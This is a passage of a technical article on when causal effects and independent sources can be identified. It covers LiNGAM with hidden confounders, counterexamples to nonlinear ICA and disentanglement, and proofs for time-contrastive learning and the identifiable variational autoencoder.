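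Vₖ = Nₖ

Vᵢ = Vₖ + Nᵢ

Vⱼ = 0.5Vᵢ − Vₖ + Nⱼ

The noise terms Nₖ, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are independent and non-Gaussian. In terms of these sources, the recorded data are

Vᵢ = Nₖ + Nᵢ

Vⱼ = −0.5Nₖ + 0.5Nᵢ + Nⱼ.

Now exchange the roles of Nₖ and Nᵢ. Suppose that the hidden variable is the patient's wealth, which raises the dose and speeds recovery, and that the medicine is harmful:

Vₖ = Nᵢ

Vᵢ = Vₖ + Nₖ

Vⱼ = −0.5Vᵢ + Vₖ + Nⱼ

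Substituting gives the same expressions for Vᵢ and Vⱼ in both models, so they produce the same data. But one extra unit of medicine improves recovery by 0.5 in the severity model and worsens it by 0.5 in the wealth model. A trial that assigned doses at random would show which model is right, but more records of the same kind would not.

Regression does not help either. The covariance of dose and recovery is 0.5 Var(Nᵢ) − 0.5 Var(Nₖ). If the two variances are equal, the covariance and the regression slope are both zero, so the medicine appears to do nothing, which is wrong in both models. If the variances are unequal, the slope is an average of the two candidate effects, −0.5 and 0.5, weighted by the variances, so it lies between them.

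The mixing matrix shows where the ambiguity comes from:

| Source | Entry for dose | Entry for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nᵢ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nₖ | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nⱼ | 0 | 1 |

No two of these columns (printed here as rows) are proportional, so overcomplete ICA can identify all three, up to order and scale. If we scale the column for the dose's own noise so that its dose entry is 1, its recovery entry is the effect of the medicine. But ICA doesn't recover the order of the sources, and either Nᵢ or Nₖ could be the dose's own noise, with the other being the hidden cause. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the medicine helps or harms.

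In general, if the hidden variable has direct effects α on Vᵢ and γ on Vⱼ, and the true effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ is β, the rival effect is β + γ/α. The rival effect can have the same sign as β and still be far from it. In an example from Zhang, α = 0.6, γ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so the rival effect is about 1.83.

Non-Gaussian noise still helps considerably, because it narrows the possible values of the causal effect to two. If all the noise terms were Gaussian, a model with a hidden common cause could fit the data with any value of the effect.

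### Hidden variables that do no harm

Every real system has countless unrecorded influences, and most of them need not worry us. Salehkaleybar and colleagues call a hidden variable absorbable if we can delete its noise, or add a multiple of it to another variable's noise, without changing the distribution of the observed variables. Under faithfulness, they prove that this is possible in exactly two cases:

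- The hidden variable influences no observed variable, directly or indirectly.
- All its paths to observed variables pass through one other variable, which may be observed or hidden.

For example, suppose a pharmacy's opening hours affect recovery only through the dose. We can add their contribution to the dose's noise term. That term remains independent of the other noise terms, and the effect of the dose on recovery does not change.

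Hidden intermediate steps are just as harmless. In an example by Hoyer and colleagues, x₂ and a hidden variable x₄ influence x₈ only through another hidden variable, x₆:

x₆ = 2x₂ + 4x₄ + e₆

x₈ = 3x₆ + e₈

Substituting for x₆ gives x₈ = 6x₂ + 12x₄ + (3e₆ + e₈). The simplified model has the same observed distribution and predicts the same result for every experiment on the observed variables. The variable x₄ has to stay because it also influences other observed variables.

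Repeating such steps produces what Hoyer and colleagues call a canonical model. Its hidden variables have no causes of their own, each directly affects at least two observed variables, and no two hidden variables have proportional effects. So we can assume without loss of generality that the hidden causes are independent, if we only want to know the effects among observed variables.

Absorption also limits how much we can learn about the number of hidden variables. Ten unrecorded variables that affect only the dose produce the same kind of data as one. Assuming faithfulness and non-Gaussian noise, Salehkaleybar and colleagues prove that if no hidden variable can be absorbed, the data determine the number of hidden variables for almost all values of the effects.

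### What the data still determine

The sign of the effect differs between the severity and wealth models, but in both the dose affects recovery and not the other way round. Salehkaleybar and colleagues prove more generally that, with non-Gaussian noise and faithfulness, the data determine which observed variables influence which others, directly or indirectly, and therefore a causal order.

The proof uses only the zeros in the mixing matrix. If Vᵢ influences Vⱼ, then every source that reaches Vᵢ also reaches Vⱼ, by way of Vᵢ. The noise of Vⱼ reaches Vⱼ but not Vᵢ, since there are no cycles. So some column has a zero for Vᵢ and a non-zero entry for Vⱼ, and no column has the reverse pattern. In the medicine example, Nⱼ has the column (0, 1), and no source affects the dose without affecting recovery. If severity were a common cause and the medicine had no effect, the noise of the dose would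 have the column (1, 0), and we would correctly conclude that neither variable influences the other.

Unlike LiNGAM, this test requires faithfulness. If the direct effect of severity on recovery were −0.5 instead of −1, severity would slow recovery exactly as much as the extra medicine speeds it up. Nₖ would then cancel out, leaving recovery equal to 0.5Nᵢ + Nⱼ. The column for Nₖ would be (1, 0), and we would wrongly conclude from the test that the medicine has no effect. Such a cancellation is plausible in medicine because doctors choose the dose to offset the severity of the illness.

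The size of the effects is harder to determine. Hoyer and colleagues observed in 2006 that, once the mixing matrix is known, the only missing information is which columns belong to hidden variables. There are therefore at most as many rival models as ways to choose those columns. The medicine example has three ways, one of which fails because treating the column (0, 1) as hidden leaves no valid column for the noise of recovery.

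Salehkaleybar and colleagues replaced this bound with an exact count. They first absorb every hidden variable that can be absorbed. Each remaining variable has a list of the observed variables it influences, and an observed variable's list includes itself. For each observed variable Vᵢ, let rᵢ be 1 plus the number of hidden variables with the same list as Vᵢ. The number of different sets of effects that fit the data is the product of all the rᵢ.

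In the medicine example, dose and severity both influence dose and recovery, so r is 2 for dose. It is 1 for recovery, so the product is 2. A larger example is the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with two hidden common causes of V₁ and V₂ and one of V₂ and V₃. The first two hidden causes also reach V₃ through V₂, so they match V₁ and r₁ is 3. The third matches V₂, so r₂ is 2, and r₃ is 1. Therefore, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 sets of effects fit the data, compared with an upper bound of 20.

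If no hidden variable matches any observed one, every rᵢ is 1 and the data determine all the total effects. To find a variable's total effects, we take the one column whose non-zero entries match the variable's list and scale it so that the variable's own entry is 1. Salehkaleybar and colleagues call this condition "very natural", but it excludes the most familiar kind of confounding. A hidden common cause of a treatment and its outcome influences everything the treatment influences, so it matches the treatment unless it also influences some observed variable that the treatment does not.

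A blood test could be such a variable. Suppose that its result depends on severity but not on the dose. The blood test's entry is then non-zero in the column for Nₖ and zero in the column for Nᵢ. In the wealth model, Nₖ is the dose's own noise, so the dose would have to influence the blood test, and wealth would too because it raises the dose. A zero entry for wealth would require an exact cancellation, which faithfulness rules out. Only the effect of 0.5 remains, and the analyst does not need to know in advance what the blood test measures. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) characterises exactly which individual effects are identifiable, since some may be identifiable even when others in the same graph are not.

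### Simulations

All these results assume that we know the mixing matrix exactly. In 2006, Hoyer and colleagues tested their algorithm on the exact mixing matrices of randomly generated models. It always returned one model with the correct causal effects, possibly along with others that fitted equally well. They also ran it on 1,000 samples from small networks of three observed variables and one hidden variable. A typical run recovered the correct graph, but the algorithm was given the distributions of all the noise terms. They called reliable estimation of overcomplete mixing matrices the most formidable remaining problem. *ParceLiNGAM* (2013) also reports that overcomplete ICA methods are often unreliable and get stuck in local optima.

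In 2019, Salehkaleybar and colleagues tested their method on two observed variables, V₁ and V₂, where V₁ causes V₂ and a hidden variable causes both. They set all direct effects to 0.9 and drew 1,000 samples. They estimated the mixing matrix with reconstruction ICA, an algorithm that permits more sources than observed variables. They held back 250 samples to choose the number of sources. They repeated the estimate on ten resampled datasets and used a t-test to decide which entries of the matrix were zero.

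The method correctly found the path from V₁ to V₂. One estimate of the mixing matrix had the columns (−0.03, 1), (0.52, 1) and (1, 0.86), while the true columns on the same scale are (0, 1), (0.53, 1) and (1, 0.9). Dividing the second entry by the first in each of the last two estimated columns gives two possible effects of V₁ on V₂, about 1.9 and 0.86. The true matrix gives 1.9 and 0.9, of which 0.9 is the true effect. The estimate was therefore accurate, but the effect was still ambiguous between the two values, as the theorem predicts.

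With the arrow removed, the method correctly found no path. In another graph, the hidden variable also affected a third observed variable, much like the blood test. The effect was now uniquely determined, and the method estimated it as 0.892, when the true value was 0.9.

They also generated 1,000 random graphs with 6, 8 or 10 variables, connected each pair with probability 0.3 and hid half the variables. With enough samples, the method made few errors about which observed variables influence which, and it did better on the smaller graphs.

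The version published in March 2020 adds a comparison with six earlier methods on the three small graphs. Only the new method found the correct causal paths in all three. LiNGAM succeeded on the graph with an arrow and a hidden cause but failed when the arrow was absent, so it must have reported an effect that does not exist. On larger random graphs, no method was best throughout. The new method was one of the two with the highest precision, the share of reported paths that are real. LiNGAM and its regression-based variant DirectLiNGAM had the highest recall, the share of real paths that a method reports, as one would expect because they have to explain every dependence with an arrow.

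The new method was also much faster than the algorithm of Hoyer and colleagues. It took less than four seconds on graphs of 30 variables, half of them hidden, whereas the older algorithm was practical only with fewer than six variables. But in the tests on larger graphs, Salehkaleybar and colleagues assumed that the number of hidden variables was known, which is rarely true in practice.

Salehkaleybar and colleagues' one test on real data is hard to interpret. From six years of daily returns on five stock indices, their method inferred that the American Dow Jones index influences the indices of Hong Kong, Japan and Europe, which they consider common knowledge. But the Hong Kong and Tokyo exchanges close before New York opens on the same date, so unless the returns are shifted by a day, the inferred effects in Asia come before their cause in New York.

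Later work has mostly relied less on overcomplete ICA. The 2024 study of single effects adapts reconstruction ICA but assumes the causal graph is known. In 2026, *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* dropped the requirement of non-Gaussian noise and instead used several datasets in which the distribution of the dependent noise terms changes but the effects among the observed variables stay the same.

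## Counterexamples: nonlinear mixtures and independence alone

Comon's theorem applies only to linear unmixing of the recordings. If a microphone distorts loud sounds, the mixing function f in x = f(s) is nonlinear, and the analyst rarely knows its form. If we generalise ICA to allow every smooth, invertible f, independence no longer determines the sources, whatever their distributions.

Some additional ambiguity is unavoidable. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then so are s₁³ and exp(s₂), so we can at best recover each source up to an invertible distortion. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) aims to recover the sources up to such distortions and a change of order. The more serious problem is that two different mixtures of the sources can be independent of each other. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001)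 therefore distinguishes between finding independent outputs and finding the original sources. For linear mixtures, the two tasks have the same solution.

### The Darmois construction

In the early 1950s Darmois, whose theorem on weighted sums underlies Comon's, also showed how to turn any two variables with a joint density into two independent ones:

1. Keep x₁ as the first output.
2. For each value of x₁, find the conditional distribution of x₂.
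3. Replace x₂ by its position in that distribution, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Growth charts for children work this way. If x₁ is a child's age and x₂ the child's height, then y₂ is the height percentile for that age, written as a fraction. At every age, a tenth of children are in the lowest tenth, half are in the lowest half, and so on. This makes y₂ uniform between 0 and 1 at every value of x₁, and therefore independent of x₁. Age and percentile together determine height, so the original data are an invertible function of x₁ and y₂. An analyst who allows every invertible mixing function has to accept x₁ and y₂ as possible sources.

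They need not be the true ones. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and that the microphones record x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. The joint density of the sources, exp(−s₁ − s₂), is constant wherever the sum is constant. For a given x₁, x₂ is therefore uniform between 0 and x₁, and the construction gives

y₂ = x₂/x₁ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

The outputs are the total s₁ + s₂ and the second source's share of it. They are independent, although each depends on both sources. Linear ICA would have found the true sources here, because it is restricted to linear functions of the recordings, and the share is not one.

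Knowing that the sources are exponential would not help. We can distort the total and the share separately, which keeps them independent, to obtain

s₁ + s₂ − log(1 + s₁ + s₂) and log(1 + s₂/s₁).

Both outputs are exponential with mean 1, like the true sources. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, we can give the outputs any distributions we like this way, so assumptions about the distributions of the individual sources, such as non-Gaussianity, cannot make the model identifiable.

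The choice of the first output is also arbitrary. We could start from x₂, or from a new variable computed from both recordings, and still find a second output independent of it. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call this result absurd, because any observed variable could then be considered an independent component.

### Hyvärinen and Pajunen's generalisation

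In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen extended the construction to any number of variables. The first output is the distribution function of x₁, evaluated at x₁. Each later output is the conditional distribution function of the next variable given all the earlier outputs, evaluated at that variable. They proved that the outputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The procedure resembles Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which takes vectors one at a time and removes from each the part that lies along the earlier ones.

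Nonlinear ICA therefore always has a solution, but never a unique one. Three recordings can be processed in six orders, and different orders generally give different outputs. Multiplying the recordings by a matrix before processing them gives more solutions, and generally no simple transformation relates these to the earlier ones.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja also describe a counting argument by Lin that shows where the linear proof fails for nonlinear mixtures. As in the proof by second derivatives, independence gives n(n − 1)/2 equations at each point. In a linear mixture, the same matrix A has to satisfy the equations at every point, so two points can be enough to determine it. A smooth nonlinear mixture is approximately linear near any point, but its local matrix changes from point to point. Each new point therefore adds unknowns as well as equations, and n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom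 remain.

### Changing the sources but not their distribution

A second construction starts from the sources instead of the recordings. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let Φ be the standard Gaussian distribution function. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each variable gives two independent standard Gaussians. Rotating this pair moves the individual points but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so applying Φ to each rotated coordinate gives independent uniform variables again.

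For example, (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the Gaussian scale. A quarter turn takes this to (−1, 0), which becomes (0.16, 0.50) on the uniform scale. The table also includes an eighth of a turn and a second point that differs from the first only in u₁.

| Original point | As Gaussians | Turn | After the turn | Back to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | 90° | (−1, 0) | (0.16, 0.50) |
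| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | 90° | (−1, 1) | (0.16, 0.84) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | 45° | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | 45° | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

The quarter turn is harmless because it only swaps the sources and reverses one of them, taking (u₁, u₂) to (1 − u₂, u₁). Changing u₁ therefore changes only one output. After the eighth of a turn, each output depends on both sources, so changing u₁ changes both outputs.

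The same steps work for any independent sources with densities. If F is the map that applies each source's own distribution function to it, the full map is

a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F,

where R is the rotation and we read from right to left. The sources a(s), mixed by f∘a⁻¹, produce exactly the same recordings as s mixed by f. For linear ICA this is a problem only if f∘a⁻¹ is linear too, as it is for Gaussian sources. For uniform sources and a turn of 45°, a is nonlinear, so Comon's theorem can rule it out.

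The rotation angle can also vary with distance from the origin. A standard Gaussian has the same density at all points a distance r from the origin, so we can rotate each circle around the origin by its own angle α(r) without changing the distribution. With α(r) = 45° × r, for instance, the point (0, 1) turns by 45° and the point (0, 2) by 90°. Every smooth function α gives another map, so there are infinitely many, and no finite list of parameters describes them all. The angle can even be zero beyond some distance, so that the false sources equal the true ones there and mix them closer to the origin.

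Applying the Darmois construction and then any map that preserves the uniform distribution on the cube gives another solution of nonlinear ICA (*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, 2019).

### Disentanglement in deep learning

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem in their work on disentanglement. A disentangled representation of an image has separate coordinates for factors such as an object's position, size and colour, so changing one factor changes only one coordinate. Many researchers hoped that neural networks could learn such representations from unlabelled images by making the coordinates independent.

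Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible in general. For two or more independent latent variables z with a density, they constructed infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and unlabelled images do not determine which of the two produced them.

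Locatello and colleagues' proof maps the latent variables to Gaussians, multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and maps them back. For three latent variables, one such matrix has ⅓ on the diagonal and −⅔ everywhere else. They acknowledge that the result is close to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's, and regard the complete entanglement of the two sets of latent variables as the main novelty.

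They also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random starts on each of seven image datasets. The choice of method explained on average only 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random start. Computing the scores requires the true factors, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without them. When they chose a setting on one dataset and tested it on another using the same score, it did at least as well as a random choice in only 59 per cent of trials.

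The theorem concerns exactly independent coordinates, so these failures do not directly demonstrate it. The methods add random noise to each coordinate during training. Stronger settings generally made the noisy coordinates less correlated, but the coordinates without noise, which researchers normally use as the representation, usually became more correlated. The theorem also does not imply that every attempt must fail. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure in real data that might lead an algorithm to z rather than f(z). Some newer methods have identifiability theorems but were still sensitive to implementation choices in the 2025 light-tunnel tests.

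### Independent outputs from dependent sources

Gresele and colleagues point out that the Darmois construction gives independent outputs even when the true sources are dependent, so finding independent outputs is no evidence that the ICA model is correct.

In the linear medicine example, dependence between the ICA outputs could reveal that severity was a hidden common cause. But an analyst who allows any smooth function can keep the dose and replace each patient's recovery by its percentile among patients who received the same dose. The two outputs are then independent, even if the medicine has no effect and severity accounts for the whole association between dose and recovery. These outputs fit a causal model in which dose affects recovery and there is no hidden common cause. If the analyst instead keeps recovery and transforms dose in the same way, a model in which recovery affects dose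 fits equally well.

Assuming some other fixed distribution for the latent variables, even a dependent one, does not make them identifiable. The Darmois construction turns dependent variables into independent uniform ones. We can then apply the Gaussian rotation and reverse the construction, which gives variables with the original dependent distribution but different values. Gresele and colleagues say that no unconditional distribution for the latent variables is sufficient if the samples are independent draws.

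### A mistaken claim about independent support

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) seemed to offer a way around these results. It replaced independence with independent support, which requires only that any values the variables can take separately can also occur together. For example, the size and colour of a fruit have independent support if every size occurs in every colour, even if most large fruits are green. The first version of the paper claimed that among continuous, bounded representations containing the same information, one with independent support is unique up to the order of its coordinates and an invertible transformation of each.

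The claim conflicts with Hyvärinen and Pajunen's (1999) result, because independent variables always have independent support. If independent support were enough, independence would be enough too, at least for bounded sources. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an explicit counterexample based on the 1999 paper. The latent variables Z are uniform on the square [−1, 1]², and an invertible matrix maps them to the observations. A second representation, Z′, is obtained by rotating every point in a disc of radius c by the angle a(‖Z‖ − c), the kind of rotation that Liang and colleagues later used.

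Ghosh and colleagues chose a = 3.6 and c = 0.9. With these values, the point (0.9, 0) stays in place, while (0.5, 0) rotates by −1.44 radians to about (0.07, −0.50). Changing only the first latent variable therefore changes both coordinates of Z′. The map is continuous because the angle is zero at the edge of the disc, and it is invertible because replacing a with −a reverses it. Both representations also fill the same square, so all the conditions of the claimed theorem hold.

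Wang and Jordan acknowledged the problem and in February 2022 uploaded a new version with an added assumption that restricts how the latent variables in two alternative representations may relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues doubted that this solved the problem, because it was unclear what the assumption meant for how the data were generated, or whether it could be tested. In the current version, Wang and Jordan describe representations with independent support as identifiable "under suitable conditions".

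Independent support is still useful if the remaining ambiguity is linear. An invertible matrix turns a square into a parallelogram, whose sides stay parallel to the axes only if the matrix just reorders and rescales the coordinates. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) later provided theoretical backing for the independent-support condition and extended linear ICA to dependent latent variables.

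### Which assumptions can change

Both constructions assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution with a density and that the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. Adding microphones does not help identify the sources, because the second construction changes the sources before they reach any microphone.

One solution is to use data that are not independent draws from one distribution. In a time series, independent sources are independent at every delay, as Hyvärinen and colleagues emphasise, whereas the Darmois construction only makes the outputs independent at the same moment. In the exponential example, suppose that s₁ changes slowly while the values of s₂ at different moments are independent. If the total is large at one moment, s₁ is probably large, so the second source's share will probably be small a moment later. This dependence across time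 shows that the total and the share are not the true sources. An auxiliary variable, such as an environment label, can also help, as can a second, sufficiently different recording of the same sources.

The other solution is to restrict the mixing function. Suppose the voices add up linearly in the air and each microphone then distorts only its own total. Taleb and Jutten showed that, under weak conditions on the mixing matrix and the source distributions, the ambiguities are usually the same as in linear ICA. Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead restricts how the influences of different sources on the recordings may be related. Any such restriction must hold for the real mixture, and independent outputs cannot confirm that it does.

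## Proofs for nonlinear mixtures that use changing distributions

### Why a second environment helps

In Lin's counting argument, a nonlinear mixture has too few equations because each new point adds unknowns as well as equations. A second environment adds equations at the same point, and these contain no new unknowns if the mixing function is the same in both environments. Enough environments can therefore supply the missing equations.

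Suppose, for example, that s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating each circle around the origin by its own angle leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the rotated variables are false sources that are also independent. If s₁ has variance 4 in a second environment, points at a given distance from the origin are more common near the s₁ axis than near the s₂ axis. The same rotation then changes the distribution, and the false sources generally become dependent. False sources have to be independent in every environment, so each environment multiplies the constraints, as Hyvärinen and colleagues put it. Each delay in a time series also multiplies the constraints.

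### The proof behind time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments τ = 0, 1, …, T. The sources are independent within each segment, and the density of source i in segment τ has the form

log p_τ(sᵢ) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ) − log Z_τᵢ.

The functions bᵢ and qᵢ are the same in every segment. Only the number λ_τᵢ changes, along with the constant Z_τᵢ that makes the density integrate to 1. For a Gaussian source with mean 0 and a changing variance, bᵢ is zero, qᵢ(s) is −s²/2, and λ_τᵢ is 1 divided by the variance.

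Let g be the inverse of the mixing function, so that s = g(x). The proof has four steps.

1. The log-density of the recordings in segment τ is log p_τ(x) = Σ[bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ)] + log|det J(x)| − log Z_τ. Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and Z_τ is the product of the constants. The determinant measures how much g stretches or shrinks volumes near x, which nobody knows.
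2. Subtract the same equation for segment 0. The determinant depends on x but not on the segment, so it cancels, and so does every bᵢ. This leaves log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σ(λ_τᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ) − c_τ, where c_τ is a constant.
3. Stack the T differences into a vector D(x). Then D(x) = L q(s) − c, where the matrix L has one row for each segment after the first and one column for each source.
4. If L has full column rank, it has a left inverse L⁺, and q(s) = L⁺(D(x) + c).

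The data determine D(x), but not L or c. A rival model that fits equally well has its own sources s̃, functions q̃ and matrix L̃, but it must give the same D(x). Therefore, q̃(s̃) = A q(s) + d for some invertible matrix A and vector d. This reduces an arbitrary nonlinear mixture of the sources to a linear mixture of the variables qᵢ(sᵢ).

For example, let two Gaussian sources with mean 0 change their variances over three segments:

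| Segment | 1/variance of s₁ | 1/variance of s₂ | Log-density minus that of segment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −½s₁² + constant |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −½s₁² − s₂² + constant |

If the analyst knew the variances, they could compute s₁² from the second row and then s₂² from the third. Without them, the analyst still has two different linear mixtures of s₁² and s₂². Within any one segment, these squares are independent and non-Gaussian, so linear ICA can separate them.

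The sources are identified only up to their order and the function qᵢ of each source. In the example, we recover the squares of the sources, which lack their signs. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the signs are identifiable too if q(s) always rises or always falls as |s| grows. Because the mixing is invertible, the recordings for which sᵢ = 0 form a surface that separates those with positive sᵢ from those with negative sᵢ. Each source is then known up to a monotonic distortion, although they warn that recovering the signs may be very difficult in practice.

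### Why a classifier estimates the differences

Estimating the density of many recordings directly is hard. Time-contrastive learning avoids it by training a neural network to guess which segment a data point came from. If the segments are equally long, Bayes' rule gives

log P(τ | x) − log P(0 | x) = log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x),

which is the difference from step 2. If the density at x is three times as high in segment 1 as in segment 0, an ideal classifier gives segment 1 three times the probability.

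The network computes n features h(x), and its last layer gives each segment a score that is a linear function of them. In an ideal classifier, the differences between scores equal the log-odds, so W h(x) + β = L q(s), where W and β come from the weights and constants of the last layer. The features are therefore a linear mixture of the qᵢ(sᵢ). The analyst discards the last layer and runs linear ICA on the features. The segment labels can be made simply by cutting the series into equal pieces.

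In simulations with 20 sources, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) recovered the qᵢ(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures on which three other methods failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with stronger nonlinearity.

The proof requires a classifier that gives the exact log-odds at every point, but a network can classify segments accurately even when its log-odds are badly wrong. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, generated data in which the mean of one recording shifted so much between segments that this recording alone was nearly enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning reached high accuracy on these data but did not recover the sources.

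### Sources that depend on their own past

Hyvärinen and Morioka's second method, from 2017, needs no change in the distributions. Permutation-contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish real pairs of successive recordings, (x(t), x(t−1)), from false pairs in which the second member comes from a random time. For an ideal classifier the log-odds are log p(x(t), x(t−1)) − log p(x(t)) − log p(x(t−1)). The Jacobian terms cancel again, and because the sources are independent, the rest is a sum with one term for each source:

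log p(sᵢ(t), sᵢ(t−1)) − log p(sᵢ(t)) − log p(sᵢ(t−1)).

This term compares how often a source takes two values in succession with how often it would do so by chance. If the network's outputs mix the sources, the log-odds generally do not split into one term per output.

The 2017 theorem allows all the sources to have the same distribution. An earlier proof by Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) did not, because it required each source to have a different autocorrelation function. According to Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, the 2017 theorem instead requires strong dependence over time that is, loosely speaking, non-Gaussian enough. For Gaussian sources, it requires the same condition as Sprekeler's proof. In 2021 Hälvä and colleagues extended the theory to much more general kinds of time dependence, including sources that switch between hidden states.

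### Any label that changes the sources

The proof by segments does not depend on time. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the segment number with an auxiliary variable u, which can be a class label, the soundtrack of a video or the stimulus in a brain experiment. The sources must be independent given u, and the network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled u.

Their theorem drops the formula with λ and q, and its proof makes the counting argument exact. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the outputs of the trained network and write each true source as a function vᵢ(y) of them. Let ℓᵢ(s, u) be the log-density of source i given u. Differentiating the log-odds with respect to two different outputs yⱼ and yₖ gives

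Σᵢ [ℓᵢ″(vᵢ, u) ∂ⱼvᵢ ∂ₖvᵢ + ℓᵢ′(vᵢ, u) ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ] = C(y),

where primes are derivatives with respect to the source, ∂ⱼ is the derivative with respect to yⱼ, and C(y) does not depend on u. At a fixed point y there are 2n unknowns, namely the n products ∂ⱼvᵢ ∂ₖvᵢ and the n mixed derivatives ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ. Every value of u supplies another equation in the same unknowns. Subtracting the equation for a reference value removes C(y), and if 2n of the resulting equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns are zero. No source can then vary with two outputs, so each output is an invertible function of a single source.

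This requirement is the sufficient-variability condition. It concerns the vector of first and second derivatives (ℓ₁′, …, ℓₙ′, ℓ₁″, …, ℓₙ″), which depends on u. At every point, there must be 2n + 1 values of u, including a reference value, such that subtracting the reference vector from the other 2n vectors gives linearly independent differences. Sources with one changing parameter each never meet this condition, because their ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ change in a fixed proportion and the differences therefore span at most n dimensions.

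Gaussian sources can satisfy the theorem's condition when both their mean and variance change, although Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner remark that even these sources are too simple for the theorem. The first derivative of the log-density depends on the mean and the variance, and the second depends only on the variance, so the two derivatives can change independently.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

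A variational autoencoder uses one neural network to estimate latent variables from data and another to turn latent variables back into data. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. In the usual version, the latent variables have one fixed distribution, so the impossibility result applies. Khemakhem and colleagues let this distribution depend on an auxiliary variable u and called the model the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE.

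Their theorem allows more recordings than sources. It also allows additive noise, in which case the data determine only a probability distribution over the sources behind each recording. Each source may have k functions qᵢ₁, …, qᵢₖ with separate changing weights, so the matrix L now has nk columns and the proof needs nk + 1 values of u. As before, the result is a linear mixture of these functions.

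Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a final round of linear ICA is usually not needed to remove this linear mixture. For smooth mixing functions, it is enough that k is at least 2, or that k is 1 and qᵢ is not monotonic. Gaussian sources with mean 0 and changing variances illustrate why. A false source s̃ with s̃² = s₁² + s₂² would be zero only where s₁ and s₂ are both zero. If it were continuous, it would have the same sign everywhere else, but a Gaussian source with mean 0 is negative half the time.

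The exception is when the sources are Gaussian and only their means change. If the sources have variance 1 and means μ(u), rotating them by R gives independent Gaussians with variance 1 and means Rμ(u). The rotated sources are an equally valid model in every environment, so adding environments doesn't help distinguish them from the original sources.

In 2019 simulations with five sources and 40 segments, iVAE reached a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while three autoencoders that ignored the segment label failed to recover them. The published version of the paper also claimed a theorem for discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew the theorem after finding an error in its proof, although their simulations suggest that such data may still be identifiable.

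### How many environments

| Theorem | What the sources must do | Needed for n sources | Still unknown, apart from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning | Change one parameter each | n + 1 segments | The function qᵢ of each source, after linear ICA |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | Depend on their own past | One time series | A monotonic distortion of each source |
| General auxiliary variables | Change in any sufficiently varied way | 2n + 1 values of u | An invertible distortion of each source |
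| iVAE | Change k parameters each | nk + 1 values of u | For k ≥ 2, a linear map among the k functions of each source |

A Gaussian has two parameters, its mean and variance, so if both may change, d sources require 2d + 1 environments. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) likewise states that these methods need more than 2d environments. Ten Gaussian sources need 21 environments, or 11 if the analyst can assume that only the variances change.

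These numbers are sufficient for the proofs, but other assumptions can lower them. Wu studies mixing functions that consist of linear pieces and replaces sufficient variability with a weaker condition, that no affine map except the identity leaves the latent distribution unchanged. With labels, d + 1 Gaussian environments meet it if their means do not all lie in one hyperplane, because an affine map that fixes d + 1 such points fixes everything. By itself this condition leaves an affine ambiguity in the latent variables. (Wu's main theorem dispenses with labels altogether.)

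### Ordinary classifiers

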